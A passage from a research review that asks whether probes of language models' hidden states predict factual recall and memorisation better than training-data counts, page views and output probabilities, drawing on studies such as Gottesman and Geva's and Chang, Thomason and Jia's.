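The main comparison with popularity used Wikipedia page views. The last column below is the difference between the two squared correlations. Adding the probe to page views would improve the prediction by roughly this much or more, because the two together should predict at least as well as the better one alone.

| Model | Correlation, page views | Correlation, probe | Minimum gain in R² |
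|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The baseline for these gains is weak because it uses raw page views, while recall rises with the logarithm of popularity. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report that the probe also did better than a baseline that used the logarithm of page views. In one test, however, the gain over that baseline was only 0.01. When Vicuna 13B wrote biographies, the share of correct claims had a correlation of 0.37 with raw page views, 0.65 with their logarithm, and 0.66 with the probe's predictions.

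Pythia's corpus is public, so researchers could also replace page views with entity counts from the Pile.

The baseline should also include the type of entity. When Gottesman and Geva translated the hidden states into vocabulary, words such as "Players", "Senator" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy. Pythia-12B answered 75% of the questions about AC Milan correctly, compared with 35% for the average entity. If questions about football clubs are easier, a probe could gain accuracy by detecting that an entity is a club, but we can know that AC Milan is a club without looking inside the model.

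### Choosing between answers to one question

Entity counts cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because both concern the same entity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether hidden states can. They sampled answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 1,000 for each of about 1,700 questions, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

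One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, and its probability of calling each answer true did so in five. A linear probe on its hidden states did so in all eight.

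On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's output probabilities (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score brought a smaller improvement, with 23.7% accuracy compared with 22.3% for the answer the model was most likely to generate.

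The experiment compared the probe only with scores from the model's outputs, so it doesn't show how well training counts would have done. The appropriate count is how often each candidate answer appears near the subject. If "Volvo Buses" appears in more documents about the B58 than "BMW" does, counting might produce the same ranking as the probe.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. Internal measurements may therefore be most useful for comparing answers to the same question, where the count of the question's subject is the same for every candidate.

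### How much remains after a strong baseline

Probes often predict correctness well on their own. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the question, before the model generated anything, whether its answer would be correct. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes outperformed black-box baselines and the models' own stated confidence.

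Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a much stronger baseline. This baseline combined the prompt, the text and form of the answer, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated answers. They kept the test questions and the baseline's predictions the same and added one score from the hidden states. They measured performance as the probability that a predictor ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

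When two models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, adding hidden states to the baseline improved prediction by 0.0016 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0040 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. Llama's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response. All the gains were statistically significant.

Hidden states alone performed better on the identifiers, but they added less to the baseline there. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the model had written was enough for a score of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. A comparison with counts needs this nested design, in which hidden states are added to a baseline, but the baseline here contains no training counts, and most of it is available only after the model has answered.

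*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with simpler baselines taken from the prompt. One baseline was the question's category, which largely determined its difficulty, with 62%, 33% and 20% of answers correct in the three categories. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline over all questions, but 2.5 points worse on obscure facts. Both differences are within the variation between test samples. The paper didn't combine the probe with the baseline, so the probe might still improve prediction when used alongside it.

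The paper's probe was 98.2% accurate at recognising questions about events after the model's training cutoff. This is less impressive than it looks, because features of the question's text, mainly the year it mentioned, were already about 95% accurate. The paper also argues that a model need not represent whether its answer is true, because that depends on the world as well as on the model. The model's own computation does determine whether it will refuse to answer.

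Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, have the data for a more direct comparison. They examined the hidden states of OLMo 2 models on questions about common entities and about entities that appear exactly once in the training data. For rare facts, a linear probe reached 84%, but the models' answers were only 54% correct. The two figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure the share of knowledge that the models fail to express. Still, the models evidently do not always state a fact that a probe can detect. Calderon and colleagues, using only outputs, found a similar gap between storage and recall. A nested test on OLMo 2 would first predict answers from the exposure counts, then add the probe's scores to see whether the prediction improves.

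### Finding the neurons behind a passage

Much of the research on verbatim memorisation inside models is about finding where a model stores a passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five methods for doing this. They made models memorise new sentences by changing only a small, random set of weights, so they knew the correct location. All five methods found those weights much more often than chance.

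They then took passages that models had memorised during pretraining and, for each one, switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a method identified. For the most effective method, the table gives the average fall, in percentage points, in the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 53.2 | 10.5 |
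| Pythia-6.9B | 57.7 | 14.7 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced accuracy by at most 0.5 points. The identified neurons help the model recite the target, but also other passages. Removing one postal address from GPT2-XL damaged its recall of other addresses, and removing a quotation from one literary work damaged its recall of quotations from other works. Chang, Thomason and Jia found web pages that contained several of these quotations, so the training data may partly explain which passages share neurons.

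The experiment tests deletion, and each search starts with a passage that the model is already known to recite. It therefore cannot show whether localisation predicts which passages a model will memorise. To test that, researchers would have to apply a localisation method to memorised and unmemorised passages with similar duplicate counts, without labels showing which are memorised.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) trains image-recognition networks to classify memorised strings from Pythia's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token. It compares its categories with those of Prashanth and colleagues, who defined recitation as the memorisation of strings with at least six copies in the training data. A classifier that recognises recitation is therefore partly inferring a count from inside the model, as Merullo and colleagues did for facts. The classifier also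 does not predict which strings a model will memorise, because all the strings it sorts were already memorised.

The small number of models studied also makes it harder to include model size in the comparison. *Guess or Recall?* covers three Pythia models, and *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) covers only the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo.

The best evidence for passages is still Eichin and colleagues' decomposition of training updates, which predicted memorisation better than loss did. However, they tested it on only 128 strings and did not compare it with duplicate counts.

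### Before and after training

A developer can count documents before training a model, estimate which facts it will fail to learn, and change the data. A probe requires a fully or partly trained model and a set of graded answers. Gottesman and Geva trained a new probe for each model, using about 2,250 entities.

Counts describe what went into training, so they give the same prediction for two runs that differ only in their random starting point. If the runs learn different facts, an internal measurement can in principle detect the difference. It can also detect the effects of training order, forgetting and later fine-tuning, which a total count leaves out. Once a model exists, researchers can also test it by asking questions, so hidden states are most useful when nobody has the correct answers for grading. Even then, they are worth using only if they predict better than signals that are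 easier to obtain, such as token probabilities.

Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment shows both the value and the limits of measuring a particular model's internal state. For each of 20 entities, they fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity. Accuracy on these entities rose by an average of 0.16, and the score from the original probe, which they had not retrained, rose by 0.18.

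The probe's scores did not reflect the model's loss of accuracy. Among 85 other entities that the researchers selected to study this mismatch, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied the entities' hidden states from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The information was still in the model, but the later layers were suppressing it, so the probe predicted answers that the model no longer gave.
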